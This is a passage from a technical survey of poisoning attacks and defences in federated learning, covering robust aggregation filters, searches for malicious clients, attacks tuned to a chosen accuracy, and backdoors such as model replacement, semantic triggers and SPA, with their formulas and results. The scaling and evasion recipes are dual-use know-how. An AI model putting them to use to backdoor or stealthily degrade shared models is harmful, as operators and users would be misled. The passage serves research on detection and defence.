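where G is the current global model, ℓ is the loss on a few examples held by the server, and c is a small constant. An update scores well if it reduces the loss, and the last term penalises length. The server averages the updates with the highest scores and discards the rest.

A model with one weight shows how this differs from a filter based on distance. Suppose the weight is 0 and the loss is (w − 1)². Each of the nine honest updates from the running example, 0.7 to 1.5, reduces the loss from 1 to at most 0.25, so it scores at least 0.75 if c is negligible. An attacker using inner product manipulation might send −0.1, which is small enough to pass Krum under some conditions. That update raises the loss to 1.21 and scores −0.21, the lowest of the ten.

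Zeno doesn't need an honest majority. Its proof requires only one honest client, provided the server discards at least as many updates as there are bad ones. In the experiments, 20 machines trained on CIFAR-10, and the server used four examples per round to score their updates. When 12 machines sent the same reversed gradient, averaging, the median and Krum all failed catastrophically, but Zeno did not. The tests covered reversed gradients and flipped labels, which are crude compared with the disguised attacks that came later.

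The server used only four examples per round, but it drew new ones each time, after the updates had arrived, so that the attackers couldn't prepare for them. The theory also assumes that these examples represent the combined data of all the clients. In the experiments with non-IID data, Xie and colleagues let the server see the entire training set. That is realistic when a company sends its own data to volunteers' computers, but a federated server would have to reuse whatever small set it could collect.

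FLTrust, in which the server trains on data of its own, never measures accuracy. Write u<sub>0</sub> for the server's update. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, weight each client's update by its angle to u<sub>0</sub>, shorten or lengthen it to match u<sub>0</sub>, and take the weighted average:

$$w_i=\max\!\left(0,\frac{\langle u_i,u_0\rangle}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_0\|}\right),\qquad F=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\|u_0\|}{\|u_i\|}\,u_i$$

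An update that points more than 90 degrees away from the server's has no influence, but one that points 80 degrees away still gets a weight of 0.17, so an attacker can still have some influence.

With 100 examples on the server and 20% malicious clients, FLTrust's error under untargeted attacks on six datasets was never more than 4 points above that of FedAvg without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack designed for the trimmed mean raised that rule's error to 72%, but FLTrust's to only 20%. FLTrust still needed the clients' updates. On non-IID handwritten digits, its error was 5%, compared with 21% for a model trained only on the server's 100 examples. A model trained on so few examples would therefore give an operator a poor standard for judging the final accuracy of a run.

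The filters make different demands on the server. The table includes FedGraM for comparison.

| Filter | Data on the server in the tests | What the server measures | Clients removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-based or loss-based rejection | 100 labelled examples | Effect of leaving a client out | As many as could be malicious |
| Zeno | Four new examples per round | Change in loss from one update | At least as many as are malicious |
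| FLTrust | 100 labelled examples | Angle to the server's own update | Those more than 90 degrees away |
| FedGraM | One example per class | Separation between classes | A fixed 30% |

Later work found weaknesses in filters that measure accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy on 100 examples distinguished clients poorly at the start of training, whereas FedGraM's measure distinguished them better with ten. They also retested the RONI filter on CIFAR-10 with 500 clients. With 5% malicious clients, the global model's accuracy under RONI was within 2.4 points of its accuracy under FedGraM against *A Little Is Enough*, the Fang attack and Min-Max. With 15%, accuracy under RONI was 62.4%, 70.4% and 48.5% against these three attacks, while accuracy under FedGraM stayed above 72%. Against Min-Max, RONI did slightly worse than the trimmed mean, which needs no data.

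FLTrust has held up better, notably in the non-IID tests by Zhang and colleagues, although the published results for PoisonedFL against it disagree widely.

### Finding the attacker

An operator can tell from the global model's accuracy that something is wrong, but not which client caused it. The operator can respond without identifying that client, by restoring a saved model or switching to a stricter aggregation rule. Excluding the attacker requires further tests.

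Suppose 50 clients sent updates in a round, exactly one update is harmful, and the server has kept them all. The server averages 25 of the updates, adds the result to the previous global model, and tests this trial model on held-out data. If the trial model performs badly, the harmful update is among those 25; otherwise, it is among the other 25. The server then splits the half that contains the harmful update and repeats the test. In the worst case, the number of updates that could be the harmful one falls from 50 to 25, 13, 7, 4, 2, and 1, so the server finds the attacker in at most six tests. The clients don't have to do any more training.

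The first step is the hardest because the group is largest and dilutes the harmful update most. This doesn't matter for a crude attack. If each half has 25 clients, the honest ones all send 1 and the attacker sends −59, the half with the attacker averages −1.4 and the other half averages 1. But an attacker who shifts every weight by one standard deviation moves the average of 25 updates by only 0.04 standard deviations. One round of such an attack may have no measurable effect on accuracy.

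To catch a slow attack, the server would have to train with only some of the clients for many rounds and see whether accuracy improves. If each test took 50 rounds, six tests would take 300, and the same clients would have to be available throughout. Non-IID data can also make the results misleading. A group that lacks the only hospital with data on a certain disease will produce a worse model, even if every client in the group is honest.

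Halving the clients is much less useful when there are several attackers. If ten of the 50 clients are malicious, a random half contains none of them only about once in 3,100 tries. Both halves almost always produce bad models, so the server learns almost nothing from the test. Smaller groups work better, since a random group of five has no malicious clients 31% of the time.

Choosing the groups more cleverly can reduce the number of tests only so far, because each test has two possible results and k tests can distinguish at most 2<sup>k</sup> cases. One attacker among 50 clients gives 50 cases, so six tests are enough. Ten attackers give about 10.3 billion possible combinations, which require at least 34 tests even if every test is perfect and the server knows that there are ten. With that many tests needed, the server might as well test all 50 updates individually, if it can see them.

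With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, and it can't split that sum into halves afterwards to search for the corrupted ones. It could ask smaller groups of clients to run the protocol separately, but the last steps of the search would then reveal individual clients' updates.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) offers a compromise based on group testing, which finds a few infected people by testing pooled samples. The server assigns the clients to overlapping groups in advance, and each group uses secure aggregation to reveal only its combined model. The server then tests the combined models on a small validation set and works out which clients could have caused the results.

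In their small example, clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. If only the first group's model is bad, the second group's result clears clients 2, 3 and 5 and leaves clients 1 and 4 as suspects. If both are bad, client 2 may be the only attacker, or each group may contain one or more attackers. More groups would narrow this down but reduce privacy. The server can add and subtract the groups' models, so privacy depends on the smallest set of clients whose combined contribution it can isolate this way. Here that set has three clients, so the five clients have only as much privacy as secure aggregation among three would give them.

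The method fails when every group contains an attacker. With perfect tests, every group would fail and the server would flag all the clients. The test that Xhemrishi and colleagues use always passes the groups with the best results, so the server would be more likely to clear the attackers in the least damaged groups. The designer can choose groups that make this failure unlikely up to a certain number of attackers, but can't control how many attackers there are.

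Xhemrishi and colleagues designed FedGT for cross-silo training, with at most about 50 clients. They tested it against data poisoning and report that, with 15 clients, it missed few attackers and wrongly flagged few honest clients. The server ran the group test in only one round of these experiments. They suggest sharing the group assignments with the clients for transparency, so an attacker who also knew which round would be tested could send an honest update in that round and resume the attack afterwards. Repeated tests at unpredictable times would make this harder but would reveal more about the clients' updates.

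Excluding clients is most useful in cross-silo training, where a hospital caught sending bad updates would otherwise take part in every later round. In cross-device training, most phones would not have returned anyway, and an attacker with fake clients can register new ones. It is therefore more useful there to filter the updates in each round and keep a good version of the model to restore.

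## When an untargeted attack goes unnoticed

Monitoring catches an attack that ruins the model, but some attackers may want to lower accuracy by only a few points. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such an attack can go undetected for a long time. Their example is FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes. Federated learning reaches 85% accuracy on it without an attack, and in their example an attack lowers that to between 78% and 82%. The operator sees only the lower figure and, without a reliable benchmark for the application, may believe that 82% is the best the model can do.

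### The missing baseline

The operator can measure accuracy precisely enough to detect a three-point loss. On 10,000 test examples, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 0.36 points. If the operator knows that the model should reach 85%, a result of 82% is more than eight standard errors too low, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Even with 570 examples, the loss would be about two standard errors.

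Usually, though, the operator has only an estimate of the attack-free accuracy, with an error of its own. If s<sub>test</sub> is the standard error of the test and s<sub>base</sub> is the uncertainty of the baseline, the uncertainty of the estimated loss is

$$\sqrt{s_{\text{test}}^2+s_{\text{base}}^2}$$

Suppose the operator expects 85% accuracy, give or take 3 points, and measures 82%. The estimated drop is 3 points, with an uncertainty of 3.02. A million test examples would reduce the uncertainty only to 3.00, because nearly all of it comes from the baseline.

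A baseline can be uncertain, as it is for FEMNIST. The 85% figure comes from another study. When Shejwalkar and colleagues trained their own models without an attack, with each writer's data divided among ten clients, they reached between 82.3% and 83.4% accuracy. An operator who expected the published 85% might have suspected an attack on this system when there was none.

An attacker could still benefit from causing a small loss of accuracy. When accuracy falls from 85% to 82%, the error rate rises from 15% to 18%, so users see a fifth more mistakes. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a company might do this to a competitor's service to gain an advantage. Customers would have to notice the loss, and the competitor could then notice it too by comparing the two products. But the competitor could also put the gap down to an innocent cause, such as the other company having more users or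 a better model design. This motive is hypothetical, and the paper gives no example of a company that has acted on it.

### When the attack begins

If an attacker joins late, the operator already has a baseline. Suppose a model's accuracy has levelled off at 85% when an attack begins and then falls to 82%, both measured on the same 10,000 examples. Even if the two test results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be only 0.52 percentage points, so the fall would be nearly six standard errors.

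If the same attack is present from the first round, accuracy rises from chance to 82% and stays there. The operator sees an ordinary learning curve with no drop, as in the tests of the Fang attacks described earlier.

There are also cases in between. An attacker who joins while the model is still improving can hold its accuracy at 82%, which looks as if training has converged. An attacker who joins after the model has levelled off can lower its accuracy by 0.01 points per round. No single round looks suspicious, but after 300 rounds accuracy has fallen by 3 points, which an operator can see by checking old test results but would miss by comparing each round only with the previous one.

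### Attacks that aim for a chosen accuracy

Most of the attacks described so far do as much damage as the filter allows. To stay unnoticed, an attacker needs to stop at a certain level of damage and hold the model there. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents FedSA, an attack designed for this purpose. The envisioned attacker is again a competitor that wants to weaken a rival's product slightly without breaking it.

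FedSA uses sliding mode control, a method for steering a system that the controller cannot model exactly. The controller plans a path for the system and pushes it back whenever it strays to either side. Here the system is the global model. The attacker first obtains a reference model R with the desired accuracy, for example by stopping training early. In each round, the attacker receives the global model G<sub>t</sub>, computes the remaining difference e<sub>t</sub> = R − G<sub>t</sub>, and adjusts the malicious clients' models so that the difference shrinks along the planned path:

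$$e_t=e_0\,\exp(-kt)$$

The constant k sets the speed. If a weight is 0.8 in the global model and 0.5 in the reference model, and k is 0.1, the planned value is 0.61 after ten rounds and about 0.515 after 30. A smaller k makes the change slower and the malicious updates less conspicuous. FedSA pulls the global model towards a fairly good model, and pulls less as the two get closer. MPAF also pulls the global model towards a chosen model, but it uses a useless one and multiplies the pull by a million.

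The attacker does not need to know the server's aggregation rule. It estimates how strongly the global model responds to the malicious clients by comparing successive rounds. It can also change its target during the attack by adding a constant C to the equation that governs the difference. The global model then settles at R + C/k instead of R.

Pan and colleagues prove that the global model follows the planned path, but the proof requires the aggregation rule's output to change smoothly as the malicious models change. Krum and the median do not always meet this condition. If Krum has rejected an update, a small change to that update usually has no effect. The proof also concerns the model's weights. It implies a certain accuracy when the target is R itself, but the attacker cannot use it to find which value of C would give another accuracy.

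The main evidence is therefore experimental. Pan and colleagues used 50 clients, five of them malicious, and tested plain averaging and eight robust rules. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, the models reached 64% to 67% accuracy without an attack. The table shows how far, on average, the models ended from the attacker's target.

| Target accuracy | Average miss, relative to the target | Average miss in points |
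|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.18% | 1.3 |
| 55% | 2.61% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.62% | 0.8 |
| 30% | 4.43% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 4.56% | 0.5 |

The attack controlled the result less precisely under some aggregation rules. With a target of 55%, the model trained with the median ended at 51.5%. Pan and colleagues also tested the attack under Multi-Krum with five degrees of non-IID data and report that it still reached its target or came close.

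The highest target, 60%, is a loss of four to seven points, depending on the aggregation rule. An average miss of 1.3 points is tolerable for a loss of that size, but it would matter a great deal to an attacker who wanted a loss of only two points. Pan and colleagues write that the attack is not detected, meaning that it gets past the aggregation rules. They did not test whether an operator watching the model's accuracy would notice it.

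An older attack, FMPA, aims at smaller losses. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, have the attacker predict the next global model from earlier ones, giving more weight to recent rounds. The attacker then alters the predicted model until its accuracy on the malicious clients' own data falls to the chosen level. If f of n clients are malicious and the server takes a plain average, each of them sends

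$$u=\bar u+\frac{n}{f}\,(M-\hat G_t)$$

where ū is the average update they would have sent honestly, Ĝ<sub>t</sub> is the predicted global model and M is the altered one. The factor n/f makes up for the dilution in the average. If the prediction for a weight is 0.80, the altered model has 0.74 and a fifth of the clients are malicious, each adds 5 × (−0.06) = −0.30 to its honest update. This is the same calculation that lets a single client move an average anywhere, applied to a modest goal.

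With 20% malicious clients and IID data on CIFAR-10, the attackers aimed to reduce accuracy by 2.5, 5 and 10 points under each of nine aggregation rules. The actual loss was within one point of the target in 22 of the 27 cases. For the 2.5-point target, it was always within 0.6 points, so the attack could cause a loss of about the size that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe.

FMPA did much worse when Pan and colleagues tested it with 10% malicious clients. On handwritten digits, with a target accuracy of 90%, the model trained with the median reached only 44.2%, which an operator would notice at once. The model trained with the trimmed mean reached 97.3%, almost the same as without an attack. The two papers share an author, so unfamiliarity with FMPA probably doesn't explain the difference. The smaller share of attackers and the different models may account for some of it.

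*Beyond Denial-of-Service* (2026) extends this kind of control to ranking-based federated learning, in which clients rank the network's connections by importance instead of sending numerical changes. In its tests, the server selects 25 of 1,000 clients per round. The attack begins when the global model reaches the target accuracy and continues for 500 rounds, so it has to keep the model from improving rather than make it worse. For comparison, the paper describes a simpler attack in which the malicious clients attack whenever accuracy is above the target and stop when it is below, which lets the honest clients repair the model. As a result, accuracy swings around the target.

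An attacker in a live system also doesn't know what accuracy the model would have reached without the attack, which researchers can measure in a separate run. Suppose the attacker expects honest training to reach 85% and aims for 82% to cause a three-point loss. If honest training would have stopped at 81%, the attack achieves nothing, and if it would have reached 92%, the loss is ten points. The attacker also has to estimate accuracy from its own clients' data, which may not represent everyone's when data are non-IID.

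### Slow poisoning over 5,000 rounds

These attacks used 10% or 20% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested whether an attacker with far fewer clients could do the same damage over a longer period, since small changes in the same direction accumulate. They ran training for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, using the strongest model poisoning attack against each rule. The attacks did no damage under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, where accuracy even rose. Under norm bounding, accuracy fell by less than 5%.

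The honest clients had many rounds in which to undo the damage. In the other experiments, the server selected 25 or 50 clients per round, depending on the dataset. At that rate, only about 120 to 240 of the 5,000 rounds would include a compromised client, and most of those would include just one. Multi-Krum can discard a single bad update and the trimmed mean can cut its extreme values, but norm bounding only shrinks the update and keeps it in the average.

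A fall of nearly 5% is small compared with most results in this field, but an operator without a baseline could miss it. The result for norm bounding is therefore compatible with their warning about unnoticed attacks, while the other two results count against it. The test does not show what slow poisoning could do with a larger share of clients.

Shome and Eiers describe a trade-off between hiding an update and doing harm with it, but that is also less reassuring when the attacker wants only a small effect.

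### Non-IID data and other innocent explanations

An operator who suspects that accuracy is too low has to rule out other causes before blaming an attack. One obvious cause is non-IID data, which also make malicious clients harder to recognise, so the operator may find nothing in the updates that confirms an attack.

The server's own defence can also lower accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, non-IID data and no attackers. Averaging, the trimmed mean and norm bounding all reached 86.6% accuracy, but the median reached 84.2% and Bulyan 81.1%, which is 5.5 points lower than averaging. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, reports that defences which restrict or thin out the updates typically lower accuracy by one to three points. If an attacker got past the defence and caused a three-point loss, the operator could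 easily attribute it to the defence itself.

The test set may also be unrepresentative. Özfatura and colleagues note that a poisoned model may do well on training and validation data and still generalise poorly. The standard error does not account for this, because it measures only the random variation from drawing test examples from the test set's own distribution. Suppose that a fifth of a medical model's patients attend rural clinics, but only 2% of the test images come from those clinics. If an attack lowers accuracy by 15 points for these patients and does not change it for the rest, the true loss is 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. The measured loss is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 points, which is less than one standard error on 10,000 images.

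### Harm that averages hide

Even a perfectly representative test set can hide serious harm to a small group. If group g makes up a share q<sub>g</sub> of the examples and loses d<sub>g</sub> points, the overall loss is

$$d=\sum_g q_g\,d_g$$

Accuracy on a group with 5% of the examples can fall 20 points while overall accuracy falls only one. The operator can find this loss by measuring each group separately. In a test set of 10,000 examples, the group has 500, and if the model's accuracy on them is 85%, the standard error is 1.6 points. A 20-point drop would be obvious, provided the operator knows which examples belong to the group and roughly how well the model should do on them.

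An ordinary untargeted attack might cause such uneven harm by accident, but some attackers cause it deliberately. *EAB-FL* (2024) describes a poisoning attack that makes a model less fair to certain groups while keeping its overall performance good. It finds parts of the network that contribute little to overall accuracy and introduces the bias there. In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients still train for accuracy but add a second objective that increases unfairness. According to *Fairis* (2026), which proposes a defence, this attack increased the disparity between groups by up to 90% (for example, a gap of 10 points would become 19), and FairFed, an aggregation rule designed for fairness, did not contain it.

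These attacks fall between untargeted and targeted attacks. The attacker chooses whom to harm but does not choose particular inputs or plant a trigger. Most robust rules are designed to protect the global model's accuracy, so they may not reject an update that preserves it.

### Possible baselines and their costs

The easiest baseline to obtain is an earlier version of the same model. It works if that version was free of attack and the task has not changed much since. A new application has no earlier version, and if the attacker was already present when the earlier version was trained, that version's measured performance is also too low.

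The operator could instead divide the clients into random groups, train a separate model on each and compare the results. As in the search for an attacker, the groups must be small enough that some contain no malicious clients. If ten of 1,000 clients are malicious and the operator forms 20 groups of 50, about 12 groups will be clean, and their models should do better than the other eight. If 100 of the 1,000 are malicious, the operator would need groups of about five for a similar share of clean groups, and five phones hold little data for training a model.

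Training on small groups lowers accuracy. In the comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, a defence that trains several models on different subsets of clients and combines their predictions reached 74.2% without an attack, compared with 86.6% for ordinary averaging. It also needed more memory on the clients' devices. With a baseline 12 points too low, an operator cannot tell that a model at 82% should have reached 85%. The operator can still compare the groups with one another, but with non-IID data some groups will do worse even if all their clients are honest. The accuracy lost with related methods is not always known. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* mentions a defence that assigns trust to groups of clients and does well under attack, but its developers did not report its accuracy without an attack.

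An operator can also train the model again with a different aggregation rule. If the second model does clearly better, an attack on the first is one possible explanation. This doubles the clients' work, and an attack that steers accuracy to a chosen level could make both models perform equally badly. When Pan and colleagues set a target accuracy of 50%, the models trained with averaging, the median, Multi-Krum and FLTrust all ended between 50.5% and 51.9%. An operator comparing those four results might conclude that the task was hard, although each model would have reached at least 64% without the attack.

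A group of vetted clients, such as company employees' phones, would give a baseline that attackers could not easily corrupt. The company would need enough of them to train a good model, and their data would have to resemble those of ordinary users. Employees who all work in one city and write in one language would give a precise baseline that does not represent ordinary users.

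## Backdoors and other threats that leave accuracy intact

An operator with a good baseline knows how accurate the global model should be. This is little help against a backdoor, because a backdoored model can reach that accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Researchers therefore use a second metric to measure backdoors. They add the trigger to test inputs from outside the attacker's chosen class and calculate the share that the model assigns to that class. Most papers call this share the attack success rate, but "trigger rate" is shorter and harder to confuse with attack impact.

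### Two objectives in one model

To create a backdoor, a malicious client trains on a mixture of ordinary examples with correct labels and triggered examples with the attacker's label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, have the client minimise

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\Big(\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(W;x,y)+\sum_{(x,y^*)\in D_p}\ell(W;x,y^*)\Big)+\gamma\,\|W-G_{t-1}\|$$

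Here D<sub>c</sub> contains the ordinary examples, D<sub>p</sub> contains the triggered ones, and D contains both. The attacker's label is y\*, and ℓ is the loss of a model with weights W. The first sum preserves ordinary accuracy, and the second trains the model to respond to the trigger. The last term penalises distance from the global model, which makes the update less conspicuous. In the paper's CIFAR-10 settings, 5 of every 64 examples carry the trigger.

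The two sums hardly compete, because almost no ordinary photograph contains a trigger such as a white square in the corner. A network with enough spare capacity can therefore learn both tasks. The attacker also has a practical reason to preserve accuracy. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an operator won't deploy a visibly damaged model, so the attacker couldn't exploit a backdoor in it.

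### Model replacement

The server averages the backdoored model with models from honest clients, whose data contain no trigger, and this dilutes the backdoor. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, overcame the dilution by scaling up the update. Let X be the backdoored model, and suppose that n clients count equally in the average. The attacker sends

$$u=n\,(X-G_{t-1})$$

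and the new global model is

$$G_t=X+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}u_i$$

Late in training, the honest updates are small and partly cancel, so the global model becomes almost identical to X. Suppose there are ten clients and a weight is 0.50 in the global model and 0.53 in X. The attacker sends an update of 0.30. If the nine honest updates add up to 0.02, the new weight is 0.50 + 0.32/10 = 0.532.

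This is the same arithmetic that let one client move the average to −5 in the running example, except that here X is a good model with one planted fault. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that an attacker selected in a single round can immediately bring the trigger rate to 100%, and that the method far outperforms data poisoning.

Scaling makes the update conspicuously large. The same researchers therefore propose "constrain-and-scale", which adds a penalty to the training objective for whatever a detector would measure. Attackers with several clients can also avoid scaling. According to *XMAM* (2022), a colluding group can embed a backdoor by attacking together over several rounds.

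Chen and colleagues found that scaling can noticeably lower ordinary accuracy, and argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden should avoid it. One likely reason is that X has just been trained on a single client's data. If those data are unrepresentative, replacing the global model with X passes on their bias along with the backdoor.

### Triggers without a patch

An attacker has to alter an input to use a pixel-pattern backdoor, while a semantic backdoor is triggered by a feature already present in some ordinary inputs. In *XMAM*'s example, the malicious client labels pictures of green cars as birds, and the global model then makes the same mistake on any unaltered photograph of a green car. A semantic backdoor can also make a next-word prediction model complete certain sentences with a word the attacker has chosen.

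*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image-editing model to create training examples for such a trigger. The editing model adds realistic black sunglasses to a photograph of a person, so a real person wearing sunglasses could later set off the backdoor.

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced edge-case backdoors, which cause errors on inputs that look easy but rarely occur in training or test data. Few honest clients hold such examples, so honest training does little to correct the false label. The paper also warns of consequences for fairness, since rare inputs may come from a minority of users.

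### What ordinary test data can measure

The earlier formula for harm to groups, d = Σ q<sub>g</sub>d<sub>g</sub>, also explains why ordinary tests don't detect backdoors. If no test input carries the trigger, triggered inputs have a share q<sub>g</sub> of zero, so they add nothing to the measured loss, however often the trigger works. A larger test set without triggered inputs would not change this.

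A semantic trigger may occur in the test data, but its effect on accuracy can be too small to notice. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 in each class. If 1% of the cars are green, a backdoor that makes the model classify every green car as a bird adds at most ten errors. That lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 points, which is less than the test's standard error of 0.27 points at 92% accuracy. If an edge case occurs once in 100,000 inputs, about nine in ten test sets of this size would contain no example of it.

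Experiments also show that a backdoor can leave accuracy almost unchanged. In *SPA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum as the aggregation rule. After an older attack that Multi-Krum blocked, the model had 92.45% accuracy and a trigger rate of 0.40%. After their own attack, it had 92.37% accuracy, which is eight fewer correct answers on 10,000 ordinary images, and a trigger rate of 99.96%.

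The operator could measure the trigger rate directly only if they knew the trigger. Even a five-by-five square of black and white pixels in a fixed position has 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 33.6 million, possible patterns. That is too many to try one by one, so practical detectors search for a trigger in other ways.

### The other half of *A Little Is Enough*

*A Little Is Enough* also has a backdoor version, in which the attackers search the range that the filter permits for weights that respond to the trigger. Baruch and colleagues minimise

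$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\alpha)\sum_j\left(\frac{W_j-W_j^{\text{old}}}{z\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

where W<sup>old</sup> is the starting model and σ<sub>j</sub> is the spread of weight j among clients. The second term makes small changes cheap and changes beyond zσ<sub>j</sub> expensive. Afterwards, the attackers cut back any weight that still lies outside the range.

The attackers controlled 12 of 51 clients and set both α and z to 0.2, a much smaller shift than in the untargeted attack. In each round, they took 1,000 images, turned the top-left five-by-five pixels to full brightness and labelled them all as class 0. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and the trigger rate, both in percent. MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits.

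| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Trigger rate, MNIST | Trigger rate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1 | 59.6 | – | – |
| Average | 96.0 | 59.1 | 36.9 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 | 55.6 | 100 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 95.2 | 52.5 | 100 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 51.9 | 99.9 | 84.3 |

On MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy by less than one point, and the trigger worked almost every time under the robust rules. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under Krum fell by 7.1 points, which is enough to notice. Baruch and colleagues argue that a server training for a new task, with no known standard of accuracy, would probably not be suspicious. Like a small untargeted attack, this backdoor therefore stays hidden only if the server has no baseline for comparison. Some of the loss may also come from the robust rules themselves, because the MNIST baseline used neither an attack nor a defence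 and the paper gives no attack-free results for the individual rules.

Averaging again did best. Its 7.3% trigger rate on CIFAR-10 doesn't indicate a backdoor, since a ten-class model assigns any given label to about a tenth of images anyway. But this resistance depended on the settings. In another MNIST test, with z = 1 and α = 0.5, averaging kept 95.6% accuracy but the trigger rate reached 100%.

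These models were weak even for their time, and 12 attackers among 51 clients is a large share. Later attacks have achieved more with a much smaller share. Zhu and colleagues ran tests with one attacker among 100 clients. The server picked ten clients per round and the attack lasted 100 rounds, so the attacker took part only about ten times. The table shows accuracy and trigger rate on CIFAR-10, in percent. "Basic" is the older attack that trains on mixed data, A3FL is a 2023 attack that optimises the trigger, and BackdoorIndicator is a filter meant to detect backdoors.

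| Rule | Basic | A3FL | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.2 / 67.0 | 92.0 / 98.9 | 92.6 / 99.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 92.5 / 0.4 | 91.5 / 96.0 | 92.4 / 100.0 |
| FLAME | 92.3 / 0.3 | 92.4 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 99.9 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 89.3 / 3.5 | 90.5 / 53.9 | 91.1 / 98.3 |

Multi-Krum and FLAME, which look for unusual updates, stopped the basic attack completely but did little to stop the newer two. BackdoorIndicator partly contained A3FL, but models trained with this defense were also less accurate.

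### How long a backdoor lasts

After the attacker stops taking part, honest clients keep adjusting the weights the backdoor depends on, and the trigger rate usually falls. Zhu and colleagues report that conventional backdoors typically decay within 100 to 200 rounds, while SPA remained effective after 1,000 rounds without the attacker.

Researchers have proposed two opposing ways to make a backdoor last. Wang and colleagues try to separate it from the main task as far as possible, so that honest training on the main task doesn't disturb it. Zhu and colleagues argue that this separation makes malicious models detectable. Their attack, SPA, therefore trains the network to give triggered images internal representations similar to those of genuine images of the target class. Honest training then helps preserve the features that the backdoor uses. A backdoor may plausibly persist for either reason.

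There is less evidence on whether backdoors persist than the number of papers suggests. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, reviewed 19 studies of backdoors planted by several clients. Twelve reported no results from rounds without attackers, so their trigger rates measure the backdoor only during the attack. Among the others, one attack kept a trigger rate of 99.5% on MNIST after 120 rounds without attackers, but 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on a set of traffic signs.

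Lian and colleagues also tested a well-known explanation for strong backdoors. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, and the assembled trigger activates the backdoor. Earlier researchers credited the splitting with making the attack stronger and longer-lasting, but they compared four attackers, each holding one piece, with a single attacker holding the whole trigger.

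The review varied the number of attackers and the splitting of the trigger separately in 875 training runs. Adding attackers raised the trigger rate in every setting measured, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning. Splitting helped mainly when the pieces were far apart, in the corners of the image.

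In DBA's original design, the attackers send scaled updates in separate rounds. After 100 honest rounds, four attackers who each used a piece of the trigger had a trigger rate 8.5 points higher than one attacker who sent one update. Four attackers who each used the whole trigger led that single attacker by 22.8 points, and a single attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the whole-trigger group. The number of malicious updates therefore explains most of the advantage.

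An operator could weaken many of the older backdoors by running extra rounds with trusted clients before release. But an attacker who inserts a backdoor just before training ends doesn't need it to persist, because nobody trains the deployed model further.

### Searching for the trigger

A backdoor detector can search the finished model, class by class, for a small change to the input that makes the model assign many different images to that class. A backdoored class may need a change of only a few pixels, far smaller than an ordinary class needs. Neural Cleanse, a standard method of this kind, then trains the model to ignore the pattern it found.

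Such a search needs the global model and some clean data but doesn't need individual updates, so a server can run it even with secure aggregation. It can find the backdoor but can't identify the client who planted it.

Removing a backdoor can reduce ordinary accuracy more than planting it does. Lian and colleagues gave the server 100 clean images and applied Neural Cleanse to CIFAR-10 models. The trigger's success rate fell to between 12% and 58%, depending on the model and the trigger, and ordinary accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Two other repairs, fine-tuning on the clean images and pruning inactive parts of the network, left the backdoors in place.

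Researchers may also test a different trigger from the one the model has learned. Models trained on pieces of a trigger responded to their best single piece at a median of 86% of the rate for the full trigger. For models trained on the whole trigger, the median was 19%. A repair could in principle disable the full trigger and leave a piece that still works. That didn't happen in these tests, but none of 15 earlier papers that used DBA as a test case had checked the pieces.

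When data are non-IID, a detector may mistake an honest client's model for a backdoored one, because a model trained mostly on one class leans towards that class. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart in decentralised learning, where participants exchange models without a server. Each participant searches the models it receives for triggers and compares any suspicious pattern with those found by the sender's other neighbours. If the trigger is real, their patterns look similar because they are all recovering the same one, whereas false triggers look unrelated because they depend on the data used in each search.

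The method, called ARGUS, reduced trigger rates from over 70% to below 7%, and accuracy stayed within 5 points of an ideal defence that knew who the attackers were. Each participant used at most one image per class for the search. A federated server can't copy the method directly, because the comparison relies on several honest parties who hold different data and can all inspect the same model.

ARGUS is designed for triggers that occupy a small patch of the image, so it may miss a pair of sunglasses or an edge case. *Attack of the Tails* gives a theoretical reason to expect no universal detector. In general, determining whether a model contains a backdoor is unlikely to be possible in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This concerns the hardest cases, and a detector can still find white squares.

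### A gap between filtering and repair

Fenaux and colleagues propose a theory of when backdoors survive, based on how far malicious updates lie from honest ones:

$$\delta=\big\|\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{honest}}]-\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{backdoored}}]\big\|$$

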